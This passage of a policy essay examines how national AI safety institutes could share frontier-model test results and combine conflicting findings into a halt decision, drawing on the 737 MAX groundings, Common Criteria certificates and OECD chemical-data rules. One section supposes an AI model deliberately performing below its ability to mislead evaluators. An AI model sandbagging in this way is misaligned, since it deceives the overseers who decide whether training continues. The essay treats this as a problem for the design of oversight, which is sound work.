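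EASA did its own check of the 737 MAX, but the information that guided it came largely from the FAA's check. EASA writes that MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" to it as either new or critical. The FAA later commissioned a review, JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), from a panel that included foreign aviation authorities and NASA. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel found that the FAA, too, had too little awareness of MCAS and had "limited involvement" in overseeing it.

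Suppose the home regulator notices 80% of the dangerous features in new designs, and a foreign regulator that chose for itself what to examine would notice 60% of the rest. If the foreign regulator examines only what the home regulator has flagged, 20% of the dangerous features escape both. Letting it choose for itself reduces that to 8% (0.2 × 0.4).

### Three days in March 2019

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive on how crews should respond to a faulty sensor, and EASA endorsed it the same day. After an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, other authorities acted without waiting for the FAA.

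China told its airlines to stop flying the 737 MAX on 11 March, and Indonesia followed within hours. The FAA told other authorities that day that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS, but it left the aircraft in service. Singapore, Australia, Britain and many other countries acted on 12 March. EASA's suspension took effect at 19:00 UTC that day, after Britain and France had acted on their own (Flight Safety Foundation, *EASA Suspends 737 MAX Operations*, 2019). Canada grounded the aircraft on 13 March, followed by the United States later that day and Japan on 14 March.

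Fortune's *Boeing 737 Grounded Across World* (2019) reported that American allies such as Britain and Australia had broken with convention by not following the FAA. The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) says that Daniel Elwell, the acting head of the FAA, reversed himself within a day, citing new information from the wreckage that pointed to similarities between the crashes. EASA had acted on evidence of similar causes the day before. The two agencies seem to have differed mainly over how much evidence they needed before grounding an aircraft.

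No agreement required these countries to accept China's finding that the aircraft might be dangerous. They acted because each controls its own airspace and because hundreds of people could have died if they had waited.

### Europe's separate review

Letting the aircraft fly again took much longer. EASA told the FAA on 1 April 2019 what it intended to examine. Fox Business' *Europe will not rely on FAA decision about 737 Max safety* lists four conditions that EASA's director, Patrick Ky, later gave the European Parliament. EASA had to approve Boeing's changes itself rather than rely on the FAA's findings alone, EASA had to complete a broader review of the design, the crashes had to be sufficiently understood, and flight crews had to be adequately trained. Ky predicted in AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA EASA Relationship* (2019) that other authorities would want a second opinion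 too.

EASA sent its own test pilots and engineers to the certification flights. *Europe's 737 Max test-flight plan highlights rift with FAA* (Gates, 2019) presented the plan as a sign of the split between the agencies. The whole review took about 20 experts around 20 months (EASA, 2020). By comparison, the AI Office began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models with 36 people.

EASA's extra review found that damage to one bundle of wires could make the tail's stabiliser move without a command, and Boeing had to separate the wires. EASA also assumed that pilots would need one second to recognise certain autopilot faults near the ground, instead of the half second in the original approval. After simulator tests, it banned one kind of precision approach that Boeing had not tested adequately with failed sensors.

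EASA agreed with the FAA that the Boeing 737 MAX could return to service. The FAA published its final approval on 20 November 2020, and EASA gave its own about ten weeks later, on 27 January 2021. EASA had favoured three sensors instead of two, but it accepted Boeing's promise to improve the sensor system later. Its review was not wholly independent, because it relied partly on partner authorities' tests for one type of failure when the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's simulator. China, the first country to ground the aircraft, did not publish its own conditions for a return until December 2021.

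The FAA and EASA kept cooperating after the crashes. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they agreed in June 2026 to streamline approvals of new kinds of aircraft, with regular reviews by their leaders. EASA also aims to bring its helicopter rules closer to the FAA's, according to AIN's *EASA Strives to Simplify Rotary-wing Rule-making* (2026).

### IT security certificates

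Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, governments recognise certificates that a firewall, smart card or other IT product has passed a security evaluation. The underlying standard's seven assurance levels measure how thoroughly an evaluator examined the product, so a level 4 certificate does not prove that a product is safer than one certified at level 2. Members build trust by examining each national body that issues certificates, before recognising it and periodically afterwards.

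The first version of the arrangement, from May 2000, covered certificates up to level 4. The current version, from 8 September 2014, generally covers them only up to level 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. The main exception is a certificate based on a "collaborative protection profile", a document in which governments, companies and laboratories have agreed on security requirements and tests for one type of product.

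This change came about because evaluations at the higher levels were slow and expensive, and depended so much on the evaluator's judgement that members found it hard to compare results from different laboratories. No single disaster caused it. The new profiles require a lot of detailed work. In late 2025, for example, the maintainers of the drive encryption profiles were taking public comments on changes to individual test activities. A smaller group of European countries, which knew one another's laboratories better, continued to recognise certificates at higher levels.

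The arrangement also lets a country accept certificates without issuing any. Cyprus joined on those terms in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025). A government without its own AI institute could use a similar status to access other countries' findings, though it could do little to check them.

### Laboratory results on chemicals

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has the longest-running of these arrangements. Many countries require safety tests before a company can sell a new chemical, and in the 1970s companies faced repeating the same tests for each country. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* describes the waste and trade barriers that members wanted to avoid. Under a 1981 OECD council decision, described in the OECD's *Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD)*, a member must accept another country's non-clinical safety data if the laboratory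 followed the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice.

The guidelines specify how to run a test, such as how many animals to use and which doses to give them. Good laboratory practice covers records, staff and equipment, so that an inspector can reconstruct what the laboratory did. American regulators had introduced such rules after investigators found that a large contract laboratory, Industrial Bio-Test, had fabricated results. A further OECD decision in 1989 set out how governments inspect their laboratories and recognise one another's inspections.

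Each country then decides for itself what to do about the chemical. The EU withdrew its approval of the weedkiller atrazine in 2004, for example, while American farmers still use it. The system has grown despite such disagreements. According to the OECD, all 38 of its members and seven other countries now take part.

OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*, published in 2019, estimates how much this saves. Its largest figure is for new pesticides. It counts *n* pesticides, each with testing costs of *c*, that companies sell in *r* regions. Without the system, each additional region would reject a share *p* of the data, and companies would have to repeat those tests. The saving is therefore

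*n* × *c* × (*r* − 1) × *p* = 11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 ≈ €207 million a year.

The OECD makes similar estimates for industrial chemicals and for biocides such as disinfectants, and adds smaller savings from shared paperwork and computer models. After subtracting €8.4 million for meetings and staff, it estimates a net saving of about €309.5 million a year for the whole programme, 75% higher than in its 2010 report. It also estimates that tests on new industrial chemicals use about 32,700 fewer animals a year.

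The weakest number in the calculation is *p*, the share of data that countries would reject without the programme, because nobody can observe it. The OECD based its 35% figure on a survey of chemical companies, which benefit from the programme. It considers the figure conservative because countries with different methods might reject far more. If the true share were 10%, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €59 million, still seven times the cost of running the programme.

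### Exceptions to the pattern

In these five arrangements, sharing data and inspections has lasted better than accepting other governments' conclusions. The OECD's data-sharing system has grown for more than 40 years. The Common Criteria members cut back what they accepted from one another, and Europe took back the decision on the 737 MAX after 346 people died.

The record has several exceptions. The electrical safety annex, which covered only laboratory work, failed within five years. The first attempt to share factory inspections also failed, although the second promised much the same thing and succeeded. The biggest difference was that the FDA spent years examining European inspectors the second time, whereas OSHA never accepted European authorities' assessments of their laboratories. Limiting an agreement to data makes it easier to accept, but regulators still need to check who produced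 the data.

Countries can also keep accepting each other's conclusions for a long time. They relied on the FAA's approvals for decades before 2019, and they still rely on many of them. Inside the EU, a medical device certificate issued in one country is valid in all the others, despite scandals such as the fake hip. But EU countries share laws and a court that can enforce them, while the United States and the EU do not.

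Recognition can end for political reasons, too. When Britain left the EU's single market, its testing bodies lost their right to certify products for the EU, although their laboratories were as good as before. In Orgalim's *Mutual recognition on conformity assessment urgently needed* (2025), 19 industry associations from Britain and the EU asked for a new agreement that would start with a few sectors. They pointed out that the British and EU bodies that accredit laboratories still had to meet the same requirements.

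The kind of harm involved may explain part of the pattern. An air crash is visible within minutes, and investigators can often trace it to a particular design. A pesticide that slightly raises the risk of cancer may do more damage over 30 years without anyone linking it to a flawed foreign study. Data sharing on chemicals may have lasted partly because its failures are hard to see. Frontier AI could cause either kind of harm, but a successful attack on a hospital network would be much more like an air crash.

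### What a frontier AI agreement would need first

A lasting agreement on frontier AI would most resemble the OECD system. Institutes would accept one another's test records, which is the weakest form of recognition, and each government would still decide whether a model had crossed its threshold. The Common Criteria arrangement is a less promising precedent because its members agree least about the most demanding evaluations, and pause commitments depend on evaluations of that kind.

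The savings would be small at first, because the benefit in the OECD's formula grows with the number of places that demand a test, and few places demand one for frontier models so far.

The institutes would first need something like the OECD's test guidelines, including for the agent tests and uplift studies that the Network's guidance leaves out. The guidelines could set a common format for logs, rules for scoring, and a minimum computing budget and number of attempts, which any institute could exceed. A fixed method would soon be out of date, since newer models make better use of larger computing budgets. Each record would also have to identify the exact version of the model, for instance with a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, because a model, unlike a chemical, may change after a test.

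Next, the institutes would have to inspect one another. If each of the Network's ten members assessed the other nine, they would need 90 assessments. At the FDA's pace, each institute would need about a year and a half to finish its nine, and by then developers would have replaced their models several times. A joint team that visited each institute once would need only ten assessments. The team would have to check each institute's technical skill and also look for pressure from its government, a problem factory inspectors rarely have to consider.

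The 737 MAX case adds a requirement that the OECD system does not meet. A foreign institute should be able to choose which abilities it tests, instead of concentrating on those that the developer or the home institute has flagged. Otherwise it would miss the same dangers they missed. The agreement would therefore have to give each institute some access of its own to the model, even if the institute usually relied on shared records. It would also have to let an institute stop relying on a partner as quickly as the 1998 agreement allowed.

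Institutes could begin with hacking tests on open-weight models, since the logs record every command a model ran. Uplift studies should come later, because another institute cannot tell from a log whether a volunteer's contaminated virus culture should have counted as a success.

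## Rules for deciding when national findings conflict

Institutes that accept one another's test records can still reach opposite findings about the same model. Since a halt to training cannot vary by country, a developer whose pause commitment names several institutes needs a rule for combining their findings into one ruling.

There are five main candidates:

- Under the any-one rule, the developer stops if at least one institute finds that the model has crossed the threshold.
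- Under the majority rule, it stops if more than half of the institutes find this.
- Under the unanimity rule, it stops only if all of them do.
- Under the lead-evaluator rule, one named institute decides and the others advise.
- Under the retest rule, a split leads to a provisional halt while the institutes test the model again together.

In the invented hacking case, only C found a crossing. The developer would have to stop under the any-one rule, but could continue under the majority rule, the unanimity rule, or the lead-evaluator rule with A in the lead. Under the retest rule, it would have to pause while the three institutes repeated C's test.

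Treaty proposals can leave unclear what happens when national institutes disagree. In a TIME essay, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory suggested that the institutes of Britain, the United States, China and other countries should determine when AI comes too close to escaping human control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends that institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, and that states pause development if the institutes determine that it does. If two institutes are convinced and a third is not, the institutes as a group have neither been convinced nor determined that the risk is unacceptable.

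### The case for stopping on a single finding

Safety advocates start from the premise that a developer that stops for a harmless model can resume some months later, but nobody can undo a catastrophe caused by wrongly clearing a dangerous one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. It notes that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

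The draft treaty would ban most training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval at the site from both American and Chinese inspectors before training began. Either could refuse, which makes this an any-one rule with two members. The rule seems to change once training is under way. A technical body could then order a pause if it saw worrying abilities, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions, so either country could apparently keep a run going.

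Advocates can also argue that a successful attack shows that a model has an ability, while a failed one may only show that the evaluator did not try hard enough. C logged two break-ins. A and B failed with weaker tools, which does not disprove C's result, yet a vote would let their two findings override it.

The any-one rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. A Future of Life Institute statement with more than 71,000 signatures does the same for superintelligence, calling for a prohibition on its development until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe. A broad consensus can exist despite one dissenter, so signing the statement does not commit anyone to the any-one rule.

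### An example with three institutes

Suppose each of three institutes reports a crossing in 80% of cases where the model has crossed the threshold, and in 10% of cases where it has not. Their errors are independent, so one institute's mistake makes another's no more likely. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the general formula for such a group. If each of *n* members says yes with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them do is the sum, for *j* from *k* to *n*, of

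(number of ways to choose *j* members from *n*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ.

Setting *k* to 1, 2 or 3 gives the first three rules.

| Rule | Halts when the model has crossed | Halts when it has not |
|---|---|---|
| Any-one | 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% |
| Majority | 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% | 0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.8% |
| Unanimity | 0.8³ = 51.2% | 0.1³ = 0.1% |
| Lead evaluator | 80% | 10% |

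The majority rule does better than a single lead evaluator on both counts. This is an instance of a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If each member of a group is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and the chance that it is right approaches 100% as the group grows.

A developer that may follow the most lenient finding is in effect using the unanimity rule, because a single clearance lets it continue. It would miss 48.8% of crossings, compared with 20% if it had to obey one institute chosen in advance. With five institutes to choose from, it would miss 67%. Adding evaluators therefore weakens the developer's commitment, even though it looks more thorough.

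The choice between the any-one and majority rules depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let a missed crossing cost *M* and a needless halt cost *H*, and suppose that one model in ten has crossed the threshold. The expected cost per model is

0.1 × 0.008 × *M* + 0.9 × 0.271 × *H* = 0.0008*M* + 0.2439*H* under the any-one rule, and

0.1 × 0.104 × *M* + 0.9 × 0.028 × *H* = 0.0104*M* + 0.0252*H* under the majority rule.

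The any-one rule has the lower expected loss when 0.0096*M* is greater than 0.2187*H*, that is, when the loss from a miss is more than about 23 times the loss from a needless halt.

The number is so high because the two rules differ only when exactly one institute reports a crossing, and such a report is usually wrong. Out of 10,000 models, 1,000 would have crossed. Exactly one institute would report a crossing for 96 of those, and for 2,187 of the 9,000 that had not crossed. Only about 4% of these lone reports would be correct, less than the 10% chance before any testing, because the other two institutes' findings of no crossing outweigh the one report.

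That conclusion depends on the institutes being equally good. Suppose A and B have such small budgets that each notices the ability only 20% of the time, while C notices it 80% of the time. If C alone reports a crossing, the chance that it is right rises to 41%. This calculation illustrates the advocates' point about evidence, but it is a stronger argument for taking C's finding seriously than for giving every institute a veto.

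The ratio of 23 also depends on the share of models that have crossed the threshold. If one model in a hundred has crossed, a miss must be at least 251 times as bad as a needless halt to justify the any-one rule, compared with 2.5 times if half have. The unanimity rule is better than the majority rule only if a miss is less than about two-thirds as bad as a needless halt, which hardly anyone would believe about a dangerous capability.

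People who accept the arithmetic can still disagree about *M*. In an invented example where a needless halt costs $5 billion, the any-one rule is worthwhile if the average missed crossing does more than about $114 billion in damage. If one missed crossing in a hundred leads to a $20 trillion disaster, the average is $200 billion and the any-one rule is better, but if only one in a thousand does, the average is $20 billion and the majority rule is better. For someone who thinks a missed crossing carries a real chance of human extinction, as Scher and colleagues do for superintelligence, no plausible cost of delay would justify the majority rule.

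The strongest objection to the any-one rule is that developers may stop following it. A developer with five harmless models in a row would have a 79% chance of at least one needless halt under the any-one rule, compared with 13% under the majority rule. The developer might then abandon its commitment, or its government might tell it to. The any-one rule catches more crossings only if the developer is more than about 90% as likely to keep obeying it as it would be to keep obeying the majority rule (0.896 ÷ 0.992).

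### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a group in which any member can act alone is biased toward acting, even if every member is honest. They consider several people who could each take a step with large effects on others, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person estimates the step's value with some random error and takes it if the estimate is above zero, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, one person would wrongly take the step about 16% of the time, but at least one member of a group of four would do so about half the time.

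The same mathematics applies "with merely the sign reversed" when any member of a group can block a step. One of the philosophers' examples is the veto held by each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Under the any-one rule, each institute can block the training run, so the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome, and the developer stops more often than an accurate estimate would justify.

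This warning is weaker if institutes report only whether a model has crossed the threshold, without weighing the consequences of a mistake. The any-one rule then adds the caution that a high value of *M* calls for. But if an institute already reports doubtful cases as crossings because a miss would do so much harm, applying the any-one rule counts that harm twice.

The warning reverses when one approval is enough to go ahead. That is the case when a developer may choose the most lenient finding and, for the world as a whole, when each country rules on its own developers. Bostrom and colleagues observe that when each nation follows its own laws, the one with the most favorable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it. If the American and British governments halted a kind of training and the Chinese government did not, the dangerous model could still appear, and an any-one rule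 in one American company's commitment would not prevent it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an internet forum reply to Bostrom and colleagues, argues that acting alone has mostly been good for the world. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support them, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War without his colleagues' agreement. An institute that alone reports a danger may likewise have noticed something the others overlooked, so they should examine its evidence before they outvote it.

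### When the institutes make the same mistakes

Real institutes do not make independent errors. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) explains that people who never speak to one another can still be wrong together because they share evidence, concepts and methods. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. AI institutes that use the same public benchmarks, testing software and automated judges share all three sources of common error.

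Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the problem to AI systems that audit other AI systems, but their formula works for any two evaluators. If each misses a fault with probability *m*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss it with probability

*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

If two institutes each miss 20% of crossings, the chance that both miss a given crossing is 4% if their errors are independent, 12% if the correlation is 0.5 and 20% if they always err together. The same paper calculates that a group of *n* institutes is worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) independent opinions, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, three institutes are worth 1.5 independent opinions, ten are worth 1.8, and no number of them would be worth more than two.

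Experiments suggest that such correlations are common. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven families of models gave about as much information as two independent ones. They also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a computer program, written separately to the same specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance, because some inputs were hard for everyone. Similarly, two institutes that share no software could both miss an ability that takes unusual skill to bring out.

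Evaluators can reduce the correlation by using different methods, but they will then disagree more often. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared automatic methods for scoring the same 2,160 AI agent runs. The benchmark's own scoring and an AI judge gave the same verdict on only 56% of them. A third method matched the benchmark's scoring on 76% and the judge on 78%. If every verdict was either pass or fail, all three must have agreed on about 55% of the runs. Three institutes that each used a different one of these methods would often disagree even when scoring the same runs.

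Which rule shared errors favour depends on how the errors are shared. Suppose the institutes all give the same answer, right or wrong, in half of all cases and err independently in the rest. The two rules then give more similar results, but the ratio at which the any-one rule beats the majority rule stays at 23. If the institutes share only their misses, for example because a common benchmark leaves out one kind of attack, that ratio doubles to 46. Adding institutes then increases false alarms faster than it increases the number of dangers found.

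A more serious case is a model that every institute finds hard to assess. Condorcet's theorem requires each member to be right more than half the time. *Jury Theorems* notes that this almost inevitably fails in some misleading circumstances, such as a trial with convincing liars as witnesses. An AI model could mislead institutes in a similar way by deliberately performing below its ability. If three institutes each had an independent 30% chance of detecting this, a majority would detect it 22% of the time, and at least one would detect it 66% of the time. When a danger was this well hidden, a majority vote would therefore be less likely to detect it than a single institute.

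### When a government wants a particular answer

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) assume that people make honest mistakes, which an organisation can reduce or multiply depending on how it combines their judgements. In their 1988 paper, they state that the members of an organisation have the same objectives and differ only in their information. A government that wants to slow down a rival's company, or protect its own, does not fit this model. The table shows how often the developer would stop when a model has crossed the threshold, and then how often it would stop when a model has not.

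| Situation | Any-one | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest institutes, independent errors | 99.2% / 27.1% | 89.6% / 2.8% | 51.2% / 0.1% |
| Honest institutes, one common answer in half of cases | 89.6% / 18.6% | 84.8% / 6.4% | 65.6% / 5.1% |
| Honest institutes, identical errors | 80% / 10% | 80% / 10% | 80% / 10% |
| One institute always reports a crossing | 100% / 100% | 96% / 19% | 64% / 1% |
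| One institute never reports a crossing | 96% / 19% | 64% / 1% | 0% / 0% |

If one institute always reports danger under the any-one rule, or never does under the unanimity rule, the result is the same whatever the other institutes find. The majority rule becomes less reliable in both cases, but its result still depends on what the honest institutes find. If a lead evaluator decides, other governments can't distort the finding, but its own government can.

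A permanent alarm is a realistic worry. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes designs in which countries would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Finke also warns that someone might spend resources to keep limits in place after safe development had become possible. A government could do this without obvious dishonesty by funding its institute to look for doubtful successes but never to check them.

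One protection is to give votes only to institutes whose governments accept the same rule for their own developers. Bostrom and colleagues see reasons to exclude a country in a similar case, where it wants to vote on a risky project but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They also see an argument for including more voters. If only those able to carry out a project may vote, the vote excludes everyone who chose not to develop that ability because they thought it dangerous. A vote among only the countries that build frontier AI would have this bias.

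### Stopping first and testing again

The retest rule is meant to allow action as quickly as the any-one rule without making every alarm final. Scientists used a version of it in mid-1974, when, as Bostrom and colleagues recount, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for resuming. Unlike AI today, the field had no trillion-dollar companies racing one another.

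Suppose three institutes test a model separately, and hold a joint retest only if they disagree. They all report a crossing for 51.2% of the models that have crossed, and split on another 48%. They all report one for 0.1% of the models that have not, and split on 27%. If the retest is no better than an ordinary test, with 80% detection and 10% false alarms, the final rates are

0.512 + 0.48 × 0.8 = 89.6% and 0.001 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 2.8%,

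exactly the same as under the majority rule. The institutes would have gone to the trouble of another test for nothing. If pooled money, tools and staff raise detection to 95% and cut false alarms to 5%, the final rates are 96.8% and 1.5%, better than the majority rule on both counts.

This rule still provisionally halts 27% of models below the threshold, but the halt lasts weeks, which is an advantage over the any-one rule. It therefore suits cases where a short delay does little harm. It is less suitable if a competitor is days behind or if stopping a large training run wastes much of the computing power already reserved.

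### Speed and national measures

Suppose the institutes finish their tests in weeks 2, 4 and 7. Under the any-one rule, the developer might have to stop in week 2, but it could not be cleared to continue before week 7. Under the unanimity rule, one clearance in week 2 would let the developer continue, but a halt could not come before week 7. The majority rule can produce a decision in week 4 if the first two institutes agree, and the lead-evaluator rule produces one as soon as the lead institute finishes. The retest rule takes seven weeks if the institutes agree and longer if they don't.

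Sah and Stiglitz also count the cost of each evaluation, which matters when skilled testers are scarce. Two institutes could test first and call in the third only if they disagreed, with the same results as the majority rule. With one model in ten above the threshold, the first two would disagree about 19% of the time, so the average model would need 2.2 tests instead of 3. Sah and Stiglitz find that the best number of votes to require grows with the group, though by less than the group does. With ten independent institutes, the any-one rule would stop 65% of harmless models, while requiring four alarms would stop about 1% and still catch 99.9% of crossings.

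A ban on sales needs none of these rules, because each government can decide for its own market. The developer's commitment needs rules for combining national findings only for actions that affect every country, such as training or publishing the weights. Limiting the rules to those actions also makes the majority rule easier to accept, because an outvoted government can still give its own market whatever protection a sales ban provides.

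The institutes must also answer the same question, which should be whether the model has crossed the developer's published threshold. If each institute instead reports whether the model has crossed its own country's legal threshold, a vote mixes differences in law with differences in evidence. For example, A's government may allow a model with a 40% success rate that C's government would ban. The developer also has to state how much testing is enough because, as Martino Lena points out, deciding when to stop is also a choice.

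### What a developer would have to promise

The retest rule probably best suits a commitment about training, provided the joint test is better than the separate ones and the provisional halt has an end date. Such a commitment could read as follows, with illustrative numbers.

1. The institutes of countries A, B and C will decide whether our model has crossed the threshold published with this commitment. D's institute is the reserve. We will not replace any of them for a model whose training has begun.
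2. We will give all three the same version on the same day, with its safeguards removed, once during training and again before release. If any government stops us from giving one of them access, the reserve will take its place. If the reserve cannot test the model either, we will treat the model as not cleared.
3. Each institute has six weeks, and will submit its finding and logs before it sees the others'. An institute that had access and missed the deadline will count as abstaining.
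4. If all the findings we receive agree, we will follow them. If they conflict, we will stop training and will not release the model for up to 30 days, starting when we receive the logs of the dangerous result.
5. A joint team from the three institutes, with a leader from D, will repeat the disputed test at our expense. Its finding will be final for that version of the model.

The order of access comes second because it can undermine every promise after it. Kelly reported in September 2026 that, at the White House's request, new American models could go on sale without UK AISI having tested them. If a commitment ignored missing institutes, a government could reduce three evaluators to two with a simple request. If a blocked institute counted as refusing to clear the model, the home government could cause a halt by blocking one, but it could already order a halt. The deadline in the third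 promise prevents the opposite abuse, in which an institute with full access delays its report to stop the developer.

The 30-day limit resembles one in Scher and colleagues' treaty, which would let the head of the technical body tighten certain limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it. A halt imposed on a developer would need a more careful default than automatic expiry, because whoever benefits from the deadline passing has a reason to stall the retest. The halt should continue if the developer caused the delay and end if the institute that raised the alarm caused it. If nobody was clearly at fault, the majority of the original findings could stand.

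The joint team needs a leader from outside the dispute, since A and C would each be defending a finding. Unlike the European Data Protection Board, the team would run a new test, so it should agree on the scoring before it starts. Otherwise, it may reproduce the disagreement. It should also check whether the model is deliberately underperforming.

The developer should have a right to reply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that companies be able to correct factual errors, supply missing context and respond to preliminary conclusions, with their objections on the record. A developer might show, for instance, that the model succeeded only because C had left a password in the test files. The developer should reply during the provisional halt, not before it, so that it can't delay the halt by arguing.

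Finally, the commitment needs a notice period for changes. Finke recommends that a country give four months' notice before withdrawing from an AI treaty, so that the others have time to respond. The four months are based on the fastest known construction of a large data centre. A developer's notice period should last at least until the training run in progress ends.

In the invented case, C's two successes in twenty attempts would stop the training run on the day C handed over its logs. If the model's true success rate is 10%, a retest of sixty attempts would produce no successes only about 0.2% of the time, compared with 12% for a retest of twenty. At that rate, the team would probably see about six break-ins in sixty attempts, and the published threshold would have to specify whether that is enough to cross it.
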